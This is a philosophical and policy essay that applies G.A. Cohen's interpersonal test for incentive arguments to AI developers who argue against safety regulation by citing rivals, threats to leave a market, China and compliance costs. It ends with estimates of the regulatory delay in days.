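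| Case | What the rich like best | What they like next | What they like least | How they would live in the outcome they like least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same work at 40% (second best for the poor) | Less work at 60% (worst for the poor) | Same work at 60% (best for the poor) | Much better than others |
| Bluff | Same work at 40% (second best for the poor) | Same work at 60% (best for the poor) | Less work at 60% (worst for the poor) | Much better than others |
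| Special burden | Same work at 40% (second best for the poor) | Less work at 60% (worst for the poor) | Same work at 60% (best for the poor) | Worse than others |

In the bluff case, high earners say they will work less, but they enjoy their jobs or love money so much that they would not cut back. The factual premise is false, so the argument fails even without the interpersonal test.

Cohen's special burden case concerns overworked surgeons who would lead miserable lives if high pay did not compensate them. They would work less for lower pay, and they can explain why. The extra money makes up for the strain, so Cohen doesn't count it as an inequality. He considers such people uncommon among high earners, because work that demands talent is generally no less satisfying than other work.

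Cohen's criticism applies to the standard case, which differs from the special burden case only in how well the rich would live if they kept working at the higher tax rate. The rich rank the outcomes in the same order in both cases, so their behaviour alone doesn't show which case they are in. Someone judging the argument also needs to know how much of a burden the extra effort would be for them.

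High earners might protest that they are not threatening anybody. Philosophers often distinguish a threat, which is made to get leverage, from a warning, which states what the speaker intends to do whatever effect the words have. Someone in the standard case who says that he will work less is giving a warning. Cohen accepts this but doesn't think it helps much, because a kidnapper who likes children, and would rather keep this child than release it without a ransom, is also only warning the parents.

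Another defence is that high earners are making an offer. The kidnapper has taken something from the parents, while the executive offers work that nobody else owns. Steinglass says that a ticket seller who won't let you into the cinema without a ticket isn't blackmailing you. The difference is important, and Cohen never claimed that high earners were as bad as kidnappers. But the ticket seller is blameless because the cinema has a right to charge for its seats. Likewise, the executive's offer is innocent if he has a right to charge whatever he can get, but the naked argument doesn't include that premise.

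Narveson (2012), in *Cohen on Rawls on Incentives and Equality*, takes the libertarian view that people should be free to exchange their services and property on whatever terms others accept. Rawls gave everyone a right to the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others, and Narveson sees no good reason to leave economic liberty out of this right. If it is included, a productive person may hold out for more money. This fully answers the poor person's question, but it also makes the incentive argument unnecessary, since on this view high earners could keep their pay even if the poor gained nothing. Narveson accepts this and concludes that the difference principle becomes dispensable.

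### Self-interest, family and other reasons

Even people who don't go as far as Narveson may think everyone has some right to look after themselves. Scheffler suggested that the rich could tell the poor, "if you were in our shoes you would feel the same way." Cohen replied that neither side knows this, and that it wouldn't prove much if it were true. For example, a slave need not be impressed when his master says that anyone born a slaveholder would have kept slaves.

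He took the underlying principle more seriously. He did not reject the idea that people may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, even when this leaves the badly off worse off than they need be. But he thought this modest right could not justify the contrast between luxury and poverty in the Britain of his day. A claim to own one's labour might justify unlimited differences in pay, but a right to give one's own interests some extra weight would probably justify only much smaller ones.

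*Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls* (Estlund 1998) argues that Cohen conceded more than he realised. If people may favour themselves to some extent, they may surely also favour those they love, and they may have moral duties or aims that compete with helping the worst off. Estlund describes two brothers, Paul and Peter, who share their family home. Paul earns about $30,000 a year running a restaurant he enjoys, and Peter looks after the house, which he finds tolerable but burdensome. Paul dreams of being a doctor in a poor area and doesn't want more money for himself. But he thinks it would be unfair to pursue an even better job while Peter gives up his hope of being a musician. Paul would have to earn $100,000 for them both to get what they want, so he will not become a doctor for less.

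Paul causes an inequality and isn't selfish. He could also explain himself to a poor patient without embarrassment, so people like him pass the interpersonal test. Estlund thinks there may be many of them, such as a man who wants paid care so that his ageing mother can stay in her own home. He agrees with Cohen that a just society would condemn unrestrained selfishness, but argues that nobody knows how much inequality decent motives would produce, and he thinks it could be a lot. He also objects that Cohen made his comparison with the Britain of 1988 instead of asking how much inequality a right of self-interest would allow in a society that already followed the difference principle.

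Estlund's cases are a strong reply to Cohen's broader claim that a society of just people would need no large incentives. They give less support to someone who makes the tax argument on behalf of high earners in general, because Paul's reasons don't apply to a person who would work less at a 60 percent tax rate to have longer holidays.

### Being one of many

The kidnapper makes his premise true by himself, but no single executive decides whether the tax argument is true. If one executive kept working hard at a 60 percent tax rate, the others might still cut back, and the poor would be about as badly off as if that executive had cut back too.

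Cohen answers with the example of a large band of kidnappers. Any member could truthfully say that the others would hold the child without him, so his own choice makes little or no difference. But if he tells the parents, "Giving us the money is the only way you will get your child back", he cannot defend himself by saying that the band could manage without him. He may be less responsible than someone who acts alone, but he is partly responsible. Cohen also cites the British philosopher Derek Parfit's example of the harmless torturers. A thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that a single press makes, yet together the torturers cause agony. The torturers need not be organised, so the example also covers people who have never met or agreed on anything.

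In one way the executive has a weaker excuse than the kidnapper. If one member of the band goes home, the child is still a captive, but an executive who keeps working at the higher tax rate gives the government more money to spend, whatever other executives do. Cohen makes a related point about a doctor who gives up some of her salary. The money might be spread too thinly to help any particular person, but the same could be said of the income tax that any one citizen pays.

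The excuse sounds more convincing in the language of social science. Cohen imagines a rich man explaining, in a detached way, why the poor should vote against higher taxes on the rich. The man describes how people like him respond to incentives as though he had no control over it. A poor person deciding how to vote has to take this behaviour as a fact, but the rich man does not, because some of it is his own. Cohen reverses the roles to show how odd this is. If a poor person told a group of rich people that they were bound to work less after a tax rise, some of them might protest that they would at least like to try to keep working as hard.

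Bertram doubts that the detached attitude is always wrong. In a society of many millions, an individual can reasonably regard the overall response to a tax as an external fact. It may also be too much to ask one talented person to make a large sacrifice while similar people go on earning high salaries. This is a fair defence of the individual, but Cohen said he was less interested in blaming rich people than in finding out what their argument could justify. Excusing one person because everybody else takes a high salary doesn't show that they are justified as a group.

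### Whether justice governs private choices

Most replies from Rawls's followers concern a larger claim that Cohen built on the test. He distinguished two readings of the difference principle. On the lax reading, an inequality is just if it helps the worst off given that talented people will insist on high pay. On the strict reading, it is just only if it would be needed to help the worst off whatever people intended. Cohen argued that people who sincerely accepted the principle would follow the strict reading in their own lives. His example is a doctor who could get £40,000 for a hospital post, although about £15,000 would cover her needs and any special burdens of the job. He asks how she can take the other £25,000 if she believes that justice forbids inequalities that hurt the poor.

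Rawls's followers answer that the difference principle applies to society's main institutions, such as the constitution and the economic system, which Rawls called its basic structure. On their view, the state designs the tax code to help the worst off, and citizens are then free to get on with their lives. Mandle (2009), reviewing *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, the 2008 book in which Cohen expanded his lectures, adds that Rawls never called private choices beyond criticism. Rawls said only that there was no reason to assume in advance that principles for institutions also fit everything else.

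Cohen replied by quoting Rawls, who wrote that citizens of a just society act on its principles in their daily lives. Rawls also compared the difference principle to the way members of a family do not want to gain unless the others gain too. Cohen tested this comparison with two brothers in New York whose well-being is 6 and 5. In Chicago they would have 10 and 6, and in Boston 8 and 7. If the better-off brother proposes Chicago, both of them gain, but his brother gets less than he would in Boston. Cohen thought that if they felt real fraternity, they would choose Boston.

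Andrew Williams, another defender of Rawls, objected on grounds of publicity. People can know what a tax law demands and can usually tell whether others obey it. But outsiders can't tell how tiring you find your work or how much you would do for less, so they can't tell whether you obey a duty to ask for no more pay than your needs and burdens justify. Williams concluded that such a duty could not be a requirement of social justice. Later defenders of his view have added that some duties of justice bind us only if other people do their share, and that taking the market wage for one's talents may break only duties of this kind. Such duties are hard to insist on if nobody can check whether others are doing their share.

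In the 2008 book Cohen denied that principles of justice have to be public in this sense. Commenting on Bertram's post, Mandle found this odd, since Cohen also wanted citizens to justify themselves to one another. He added that he owes his wife, but not his fellow citizens, an explanation of how he divides his time between work and family. Cohen could reply that he asks for an explanation only when somebody uses the behaviour to argue for a policy. A man who quietly works shorter hours doesn't have to justify himself, but he does if he tells Parliament that taxes must stay low because he will work less if they rise. The objection about publicity is also weaker when other people can easily see what the speaker is doing.

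Another defence is based on freedom of occupation. If pay is equal and people can choose their jobs, some talented people will pick pleasant work that helps others less, and a government seems able to move them only by compulsion or extra pay. Leary (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Incentives, Structures and Ethos*, examines this as a trilemma between equality, efficiency and free choice of work. Cohen thought that a society could have all three if talented people believed in equality and freely chose useful work at ordinary pay. They would not be under compulsion, because they would be acting on their own moral beliefs. But his solution depends on enough people holding those beliefs, which raises Scheffler's question about motivation again.

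Leary also argues that Cohen read Rawls too narrowly, because Rawls's other principles limit incomes as well. Estlund had made a similar point. Rawls wanted citizens to have roughly equal political influence, and large fortunes can undermine that equality even when they help the poor.

By 2008 Cohen had gone further than in the lectures and held that justice requires "(virtually) unqualified equality itself" (quoted in Pleasants 2023, *If You're an Egalitarian … So What?*). He no longer regarded the difference principle as a principle of justice, only as a useful rule for running a society. The philosopher Johannsen argues that this undermines Cohen's earlier charge that Rawls was inconsistent, since Rawls need not apply a mere rule for running society to personal choices. This is a serious problem for Cohen's criticism of Rawls, but the interpersonal test does not depend on that criticism.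 The test requires only a speaker who supports a policy by predicting his own avoidable behaviour, and an audience entitled to ask him about it.

### Paying anyway

Cohen thought it could be reckless to remove the incentives if high earners really would work less at 60 percent and poor people really would suffer, so he did not conclude that Britain should raise the tax. He said he would have joined the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin in telling the Soviet Union's better-off peasants to enrich themselves, without supposing that justice demanded it. Parents who pay a ransom make a sensible decision in an unjust situation, and a legislature that keeps taxes low for the sake of the poor may be doing the same, which Cohen called damage limitation.

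Cohen did not think that people always have to accept such terms. Poor voters could believe the factual premise and still vote for the higher tax, because they did not want to condone the way the rich were using their power. Workers sometimes stay on strike for longer than any pay rise could be worth to them, and he did not consider this irrational. Whether to refuse depends on the stakes. When a child's life is in danger, the parents should almost certainly pay the ransom. People with less to lose might reasonably refuse an unjust demand, even if giving in would leave everyone better off.

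## Applying Cohen's test to AI developers

When an AI developer makes the rivals argument, an executive is usually addressing a legislature and the people it represents. Under Cohen's test, this audience can ask why the argument's factual premises are true. If they are true because of what the company intends to do, the executive owes the audience a reason for that intention, but mostly doesn't owe one for what somebody else will do. The threat to leave, the warning about competitors at home and the warning about China differ on this point, so they should be judged separately.

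### Threats to leave and what followed

A company that argues against regulation by saying it would leave a jurisdiction or withhold a product there is the closest to Cohen's kidnapper, because the company itself decides whether to do so.

On 24 May 2023 Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to follow the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* quotes him: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He added that there were technical limits to what was possible. According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023), he had heard that the EU would soften the draft. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, answered that the rules "cannot be bargained". On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI of course had no plans to leave.

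OpenAI stayed in Europe, and in July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It considered the code a workable way to meet the rules and grow in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A year later, as enforcement approached, the company explained how its safety work matched the code, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

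OpenAI was vaguer about who would leave when it opposed California's SB 1047. In its letter of 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also quoted a warning by Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Fortune (2024) reported this as a claim that companies would leave if the bill passed, but OpenAI never wrote what it would do itself. Cohen had noticed academics doing the same when they said that "academics" would go abroad. Lofgren, whose letter the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, was predicting what other people would do, but OpenAI belonged to the small group of companies whose conduct it was predicting when it repeated her warning.

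State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that leaving made no sense because the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based (PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). Newsom then vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether companies would have left.

The nearest thing to a test came with SB 53, the disclosure law that Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect in January 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned that a safety law would drive talent out of California. OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving the state that September, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder, but because of opposition to the company's plan to restructure, which the state's attorney general was reviewing. Four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI agreed with the attorney general to keep its headquarters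 in California and to give 21 days' notice of any move. In the signed agreement, published by the California Attorney General (2025), the parties recorded that OpenAI had been able to grow "in large part because California is its home", which gave it access to talent and ideas.

This evidence is limited because OpenAI made the promise so that the attorney general would not oppose its restructuring, and the promise is subject to its directors' legal duties. SB 53 also requires much less than SB 1047 would have. OpenAI stayed under a disclosure law, but that is little evidence of whether it would stay under a strict testing law.

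Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice on 18 July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). City AM's *Meta* quotes his prediction that the code would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Signing was voluntary, so refusing was not a threat to leave. But Meta is one of the few companies that could deploy such models in Europe, so whether his prediction came true depended partly on Meta. In 2024 it had announced that it would keep its next Llama models, which could process images as well as text, out of the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable.

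Meta stayed in Europe. It banned other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp and later charged them for access, and the European Commission ordered it to restore the old terms while an investigation continued. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the decision, which the Commission published in full in October 2026. A company about to leave would have had little reason to fight over that market. Meta also remained subject to the Act after refusing the code. Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) describes draft EU rules that would cover Meta's AI and let investigators restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

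### Bluff, special burden or standard case

Cohen's three cases carry over to companies fairly well. A company that threatens to leave is bluffing if it would stay. It is in the standard case if it would leave even though it could comply and still do very well. It has a special burden if complying would leave it badly off, for example because it would lose money on every customer in that market.

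Bluffing is probably more common here than in Cohen's tax example. An executive who works less gets longer holidays, whereas a company that leaves a market saves the cost of compliance but loses its customers to competitors. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in profit in some market and a new rule would cost it $200 million. Leaving would lose it $1.8 billion a year, so it would gain only if its exit deterred other governments from adopting rules that would have cost it more than that. The Decoder (2023) commented on Altman's remark that OpenAI had of course never planned to cede a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

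Altman's threat therefore looks most like a bluff, though the final Act differed from the draft he criticized, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under that draft. He also framed the threat as a question of whether OpenAI could comply. An honest claim of inability passes Cohen's test, but it may not be a good argument against the rule. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, said that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data, transparency and safety, its systems "aren't fit for the European market". A safety standard is supposed to keep out products that cannot meet it. Inability counts against the rule when the requirement is impossible to meet and protects nobody, or when it also keeps out safe products.

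OpenAI's position on SB 1047 is harder to classify. A company with a special burden should be able to name the requirement that causes it, but OpenAI argued mainly that Congress should regulate instead of the states. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, points out that OpenAI could have proposed amendments months earlier, including one to end the California law once Congress had passed a similar one. Anthropic did propose changes, and after the legislature made some of them, Anthropic concluded that the bill presented "a feasible compliance burden". Saunders also criticises Anthropic for persuading legislators to drop a new state body that would have overseen frontier models. Still, Anthropic's conclusion is evidence against a special burden on OpenAI, a larger company in the same business. OpenAI was probably either bluffing or in the standard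 case, but because the bill was vetoed, it is impossible to say which.

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is the right kind of argument for a special burden, because a company cannot easily budget for a rule it can't interpret. But OpenAI was willing to sign the same text, and Meta could afford good lawyers. When Meta withheld its Llama models in 2024, it looks like the standard case. Holding back one model costs far less than leaving a continent, so legislators should take a threat to delay or withhold a particular product more seriously than a threat to leave. A threat to move a headquarters is credible only if moving would free the company from the rule, and moving would not have freed a company from SB 1047.

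In the standard case, the threat to leave fails Cohen's test. The executive tells people that they will lose a useful product if they insist on making it safer. When they ask why, he cannot say that the loss is unavoidable, because his company would be choosing to leave.

### Competitors at home

The developers as a group make it true that competitors would take the place of any one of them, though no single developer does. Suppose the heads of the five largest American developers testify together that lawmakers must not slow any one of them, because the other four would overtake it. A committee member can ask why the other four would not slow down too. An executive testifying alone could blame the others, but the five testifying together have nobody else to blame.

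AI developers are in much the same position as Cohen's band of kidnappers, but a developer has a better excuse than a member of the band. A kidnapper who goes home has at least stopped doing wrong. A careful developer that slows down alone may hand the lead to a careless one, and in Gan's model it achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, so it can reasonably refuse to go first. When Sacks told the companies that they needed nobody's permission to slow down, he missed that permission doesn't help a company if slowing down alone achieves little.

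The excuse that competitors would take a company's place applies only while those competitors remain free to race. A company that would slow down if its competitors did has good reason to welcome a law that makes them all do so. It may still have a good objection to a particular law, such as that it is badly drafted, aimed at the wrong risk or harmful to the country's position against China, but it can no longer object that its American competitors would take its place. Cohen describes people who complain about the city's street cleaners while throwing their hamburger boxes into the gutter. A developer that lobbies against common rules and then says it cannot slow down because there are none is inconsistent in the same way.

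A developer making this argument also has to show that the public would lose, not just the company. Katja Grace argued in TIME that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, though it may matter a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. Saunders thinks some Western developers would handle dangerous technology more responsibly than others, but he is unsure how much more and says the difference could change. If five companies each claim to be more careful than all the others, at least four are wrong.

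This version therefore passes Cohen's test when one company uses it to defend not slowing down alone, but not when the company uses it to object to a rule that binds all the competitors it mentions.

### China

An American developer that predicts China will overtake the United States is mostly predicting what Chinese companies and officials will do. Cohen imagines a poor person complaining about rich people's demands to someone who isn't rich. The listener can fairly answer, "That has nothing to do with me. The fact is that they do." A rich man who gives the same answer about "we" is talking nonsense. On China, the American developer is like the listener who isn't rich. An American executive doesn't have to justify the plans of a laboratory in Beijing, just as Harold Wilson's ministers did not have to justify the behaviour of bankers in Zurich.

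So the China version passes the test as far as the rival's conduct goes, and a legislator has to judge it on the evidence. But the developer still has to answer for its own conduct. It influences how much a rule would slow it, because it decides how many people and how much compute to assign to compliance. It may also have helped the rival, for instance by guarding its models so badly that others could copy them. If so, it can't describe the rival's progress as something it had no part in. Amodei is more consistent here, because he worries about a Chinese lead and has also asked for tighter chip controls to prevent one.

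Whether Americans and Chinese owe each other justifications depends on how far a justificatory community extends, which Cohen left open. He thought some people might extend it to all of humanity, and said that in that case an argument that rich countries could not make to poor ones face to face would be flawed. Under that wider standard, an American developer will say that it has to race because the Chinese will, and a Chinese developer will say the same about the Americans. Each makes the other's premise true, like Moscow's generals and the Lithuanians in Cohen's example, and they would have to discuss whether either of them should race.

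Companies cannot hold that discussion for their governments, so politicians who make the China argument bear more responsibility for it than companies do. When Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge, he was one of the people who could help arrange limits on both sides. He expected Trump and Xi to make commitments to each other but rejected an international agency for AI, so it is fair to ask how else he would hold China to its word.

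### Duties to shareholders

An executive might say he has no choice, because directors must act in shareholders' interests. If that were true, the company could not behave differently, and Cohen's question would be unfair.

Directors' duty to shareholders is a weak defence against a binding rule, because directors have to obey the law and the duty can't prevent a company from complying. At most, the duty explains why a company won't slow down voluntarily, and even there, American courts give directors wide discretion over business decisions. If the duty did bind directors, shareholders could still be asked why they insist on a policy that endangers other people.

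OpenAI is less able than most companies to use this defence. Its 2025 agreement with California requires the directors of its for-profit arm to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A safety committee of the controlling non-profit can halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, cleared the restructuring a day after the California agreement, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, called the mission rule a critical foundational requirement. An OpenAI executive therefore cannot tell a committee that duties to investors prevent the company from putting safety first. The executive might still cite those duties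 to justify moving the headquarters, because the promise to stay in California is subject to the directors' legal duties.

It is uncertain how well the arrangement works in practice. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports unanswered questions about the safeguards for the non-profit's independence. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked the attorney general to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). It argued that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman showed the company abandoning its charitable mission for profit. If the coalition is right, the company has been ignoring its duties rather than being forced to act by them.

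### "Someone else will do it"

Developers also say that refusing to build a dangerous system would be pointless because someone else would build it. Cohen's reply to the member of the kidnapping band applies here. He argues that a person who can be replaced still shares responsibility for what the group does.

The better version of this defence is that the replacement would be worse. Suppose one of the kidnappers joined because he feared that a crueller man would otherwise guard the child. He brings her food and keeps the others away from her. He has a real defence, which Cohen's example does not address, and many people who work at AI companies for the sake of safety see themselves in roughly this way. But we would still expect him to treat the child better than the other man would, to leave or help her escape if he got the chance, and certainly not to obstruct the police. The defence can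 justify working for a frontier developer, but not the developer's opposition to an industry-wide rule, because that rule would also restrain its worse rivals.

Saunders sets out conditions under which a developer could honestly use the defence. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people and justifying it by saying that the world is better off if the developer wins. He wants a racing developer to write down in advance when it would stop, for instance if its lead grew large or its rival became less dangerous, and to keep checking how close the rival is. His model is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who joined the wartime project to build an atomic bomb because he feared Hitler would get one first, and resigned once it was clear that Germany would not. Saunders accepts that an AI company can't realistically send everybody home. But it could stop making its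 models more capable and work on making existing ones more reliable, so a company that says it can't stop racing is probably unwilling to.

The defence that a rival would do the same work also undermines a developer's threat to leave a jurisdiction. If another company would quickly take over the work, the government loses little if the developer leaves. The developer can hold both positions only if its replacement would be noticeably less careful, and it has to show that this is true.

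### Whether talk of a race causes the race

Critics often call the rivals argument self-fulfilling, since developers race because they expect others to, and the others then see them racing. Saunders makes the narrower claim that negotiation is certain to fail if nobody tries it, and that trying requires little compared with racing. Grace points out that people in a race can talk to each other, make commitments, check whether others keep them and ask governments to regulate.

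The charge is strong against American developers, because they all know one another and answer to the same government. But they have made some attempts to escape the race. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Saunders considers this clause mostly unrealistic, though he gives the company partial credit for a separate attempt that failed. The September 2026 call for a slowdown was a more serious attempt, and executives who backed it have a good answer to the charge that they only ever used the race as an excuse.

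The charge that the argument is self-fulfilling is weaker against the China version. The Chinese government adopted its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, before American companies had made much public use of the argument, so American talk did not start the Chinese effort, though it may affect how fast that effort moves. Even a partly self-fulfilling belief can be a good reason to act if the other side would probably have raced anyway. Saunders admits that he is afraid of an authoritarian state developing dangerous AI, but he is more afraid that both sides will escalate and cut corners.

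### Whether companies owe the public an explanation

A company might reply that it is a private business and doesn't have to explain its plans to anyone. That is a good answer for most of its plans, but when an executive tells legislators to drop a bill because of what his company will do, they can fairly ask why the company will do it.

A developer that makes no claim to be serving the public could say that it will follow whatever law exists and that protecting people is the government's job. This position is coherent, but it gives up the moral part of the rivals argument, because the developer is no longer asking legislators to reject the rule for the sake of safety. Frontier developers rarely take it. OpenAI opened its letter on SB 1047 by describing its goal of safe AGI for the benefit of all humanity, and it objected to the bill as a San Francisco company worried about California's future.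 Cohen noticed that rich people in Britain were keen to talk about community when poor people became militant, and less keen when the subject was their own pay. A company that speaks as a member of the community, as OpenAI did, has accepted that other members can question it.

The EU's relationship with an American developer is less close, and a European legislator could treat OpenAI the way Wilson treated the bankers in Zurich. But the bankers were reacting from outside the country, while a developer that sells to Europeans and lobbies on their laws has much less reason to expect to be treated as an outsider. Van Sparrentak treated Altman as responsible for his demand by answering that European legislators would not let American companies blackmail them.

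Companies' claims are also easier to check than those of the people in Cohen's examples. Nobody can verify how tired a surgeon would be at a lower salary, but a legislature can ask for a company's compliance budget and take testimony from its engineers. It can often find out whether the company is unable to comply or only unwilling.

### What a failed test changes for a legislator

A company that fails the test may still be telling the truth. It may intend to withhold its next model, and people may be worse off without that model. Similarly, Cohen's kidnapper is shameless to argue that the parents should pay, but he still has their child. A legislator would be wrong to ignore a prediction just because a self-interested executive made it, since an independent economist could make the same prediction and easily pass the test.

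When an argument fails Cohen's test, its premise describes a decision that someone can change. If an economist says that a bill will slow AI research by two months, a legislator can only check the estimate or amend the bill. If a developer says it will withhold its models, the legislator can also ask the developer to reconsider, require notice of any withdrawal, or invite competitors to serve the customers it would abandon. The developer knows its plans best, but it gains if legislators believe it will withdraw, so its past conduct is better evidence than its testimony.

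Under Cohen's test, a developer that could comply with a reasonable rule but chooses to withdraw shares the blame for what its customers lose. Cohen thought poor people could reasonably accept the rich's terms, but could not honestly tell the rich that those terms were reasonable. Similarly, a legislator may be right to weaken a bill to keep a company in the state, but should describe the change as a concession.

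Another reason to refuse is that paying one kidnapper encourages others, and a legislature that drops a bill after one threat to leave can expect more. How much this matters depends on what people would lose if the company left. A state might risk losing a chatbot that has several good substitutes, but should be more careful if hospitals depend on the product. None of this applies to the China version of the argument, because legislators have no reason to punish an American company for predicting what someone else will do.

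### Five questions for a hearing

A legislator can apply most of the test by asking an executive these questions under oath.

1. "If this bill passes, what will your own company do?" Many witnesses will talk about "companies" or "innovators", as OpenAI did in 2024. Cohen noted that a rich person can make the incentive argument without embarrassment if he adds that he personally would not work less. A developer can do the same by promising to comply and stay. If it won't promise, the committee should treat the warning as a statement of the company's own intentions.

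2. "Which requirement could you not meet, and which would you only prefer not to meet?" A company with a special burden should be able to name the clause, estimate the cost and suggest different wording. The committee can then ask a competitor that supports the bill how it expects to manage. If the witness has no clause in mind, the burden is probably not very special.

3. "Would you support this bill if it bound every competitor that sells here?" A company whose worry is competitors at home should say yes, perhaps with amendments. If it says no, the committee should set aside what it has heard about those competitors and ask for the real objection.

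4. "What evidence would convince you that your rival is too far behind, or too careful, to justify the race, and what would you do then?" This is Saunders's demand for an exit plan. An executive who can't describe any such evidence has not shown that the race is the reason for the company's speed. A good answer would include a number of months for the lead, the source of that estimate and a particular change the company would make.

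5. "What have you done in the past year that helped this rival, and what have you done to get it to slow down?" On China, this is the main question that the test leaves for the company to answer. A developer that has protected its models well and pressed for an agreement can fairly say that the rest is up to Beijing and Washington.

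## Measuring how much a rule would slow a developer

The second premise of the rivals argument is that the rule would slow the developer that has to follow it. Almost any rule does this a little, so a legislator needs to know roughly how many days the developer would lose and how that compares with its lead over rivals.

A rule can slow a developer in five ways. Staff have to write reports and answer regulators. Safety tests use compute that could have gone into training. The rule may delay the release of a finished model or work on the next one. Unclear wording or heavy fines may also make a company go more slowly than the law requires. Only the extra burden counts, so a law requiring safety tests does little to slow a developer that already runs them.

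### Paperwork and fines

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report to it every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protect these models and how the models did in safety tests. It estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that the reports would take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months' work for one person. CCIA (2024), a trade group for computer and internet companies, replied that this "vastly underestimates" the work and asked for reports once or twice a year instead, but it gave no figure of its own. If the department's estimate was thirty times too low, each company would need about five full-time employees for the reporting. The proposal was based on the Biden order that Trump revoked.

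Fines are harder to cost because nobody knows how courts will read a new law. The two California bills show how much the drafting matters. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. If a company spends $500 million on compute for a model and its lawyers estimate a 5% chance of a first violation, the expected fine is up to $2.5 million under SB 1047 and at most $50,000 under SB 53. SB 1047 also required companies to have safety protocols and a way to shut the model down in place before training began, so a company that was unsure what these terms meant might have delayed training. SB 53 applies mostly when a company deploys a model.

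### What testing laws add to the cost of training

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in late 2025 what laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would cost. He started with the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run safety tests on publicly available models, which he put at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company like OpenAI to do the same work at higher salaries. He guessed that OpenAI would spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, so testing would add 0.1% or less. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1%. He allowed perhaps another 1% for the outside audits and chip location checks he expected safety advocates to ask for next. With that 2% added, if the United States could have trained a model ten times as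 big as China's best before these laws, it could train one about 9.8 times as big afterwards.

His figure for GPT-6 looks much too high for a single training run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, puts training programmes for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars and expects one to three billion dollars per model in late 2027. If a run cost $500 million, $25 million of testing would add 5%. That percentage is also too high, because the $25 million is a yearly budget that would cover every model the company trained that year, and the final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Alexander's 1% therefore depends mainly on what company staff told him.

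The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) independently reached a similar result. It estimated that complying with the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The Future Society was recommending tougher rules than the negotiators were considering, so it had some reason to want a low estimate, though it says its assumptions were very conservative.

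The main opposing estimate is that the EU AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites this figure from a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues, published three years before the Act became law, and adds that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some kinds of system. These figures fit ordinary AI products much better than frontier models, since €400,000 is about 17% of a €2.4 million project but less than 0.1% of a €500 million training run.

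*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high compliance costs give companies a reason to get around as much of the Act as they can, while fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue push them to obey its letter. A company that responds this way slows down less than the estimates assume, but the public gets less protection than lawmakers intended.

### Converting cost into days

A developer that has to spend 1% more on each model can, for the same money, train a model about 1% smaller. Because training runs keep growing, it reaches any given size slightly later than it would have. If an added cost is a fraction c of the total, and training grows by a factor g each year, the delay is

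days lost = 365 × ln(1 + c) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With fourfold growth a year, a 1% cost comes to 2.6 days. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of measurements last updated in November, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate a 1% cost is 2.3 days and a 2% cost is 4.5 days. The research group's uncertainty range is four- to sixfold, which puts the 1% cost between 2.0 and 2.6 days.

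Compute is the right measure for tests that run on the same chips as training. Salaries and legal fees should be measured in money instead. The cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute, because chips give more computing power per dollar each year. At that rate, spending equal to 1% of the training cost amounts to a delay of 2.9 days, and 2% to 5.8 days.

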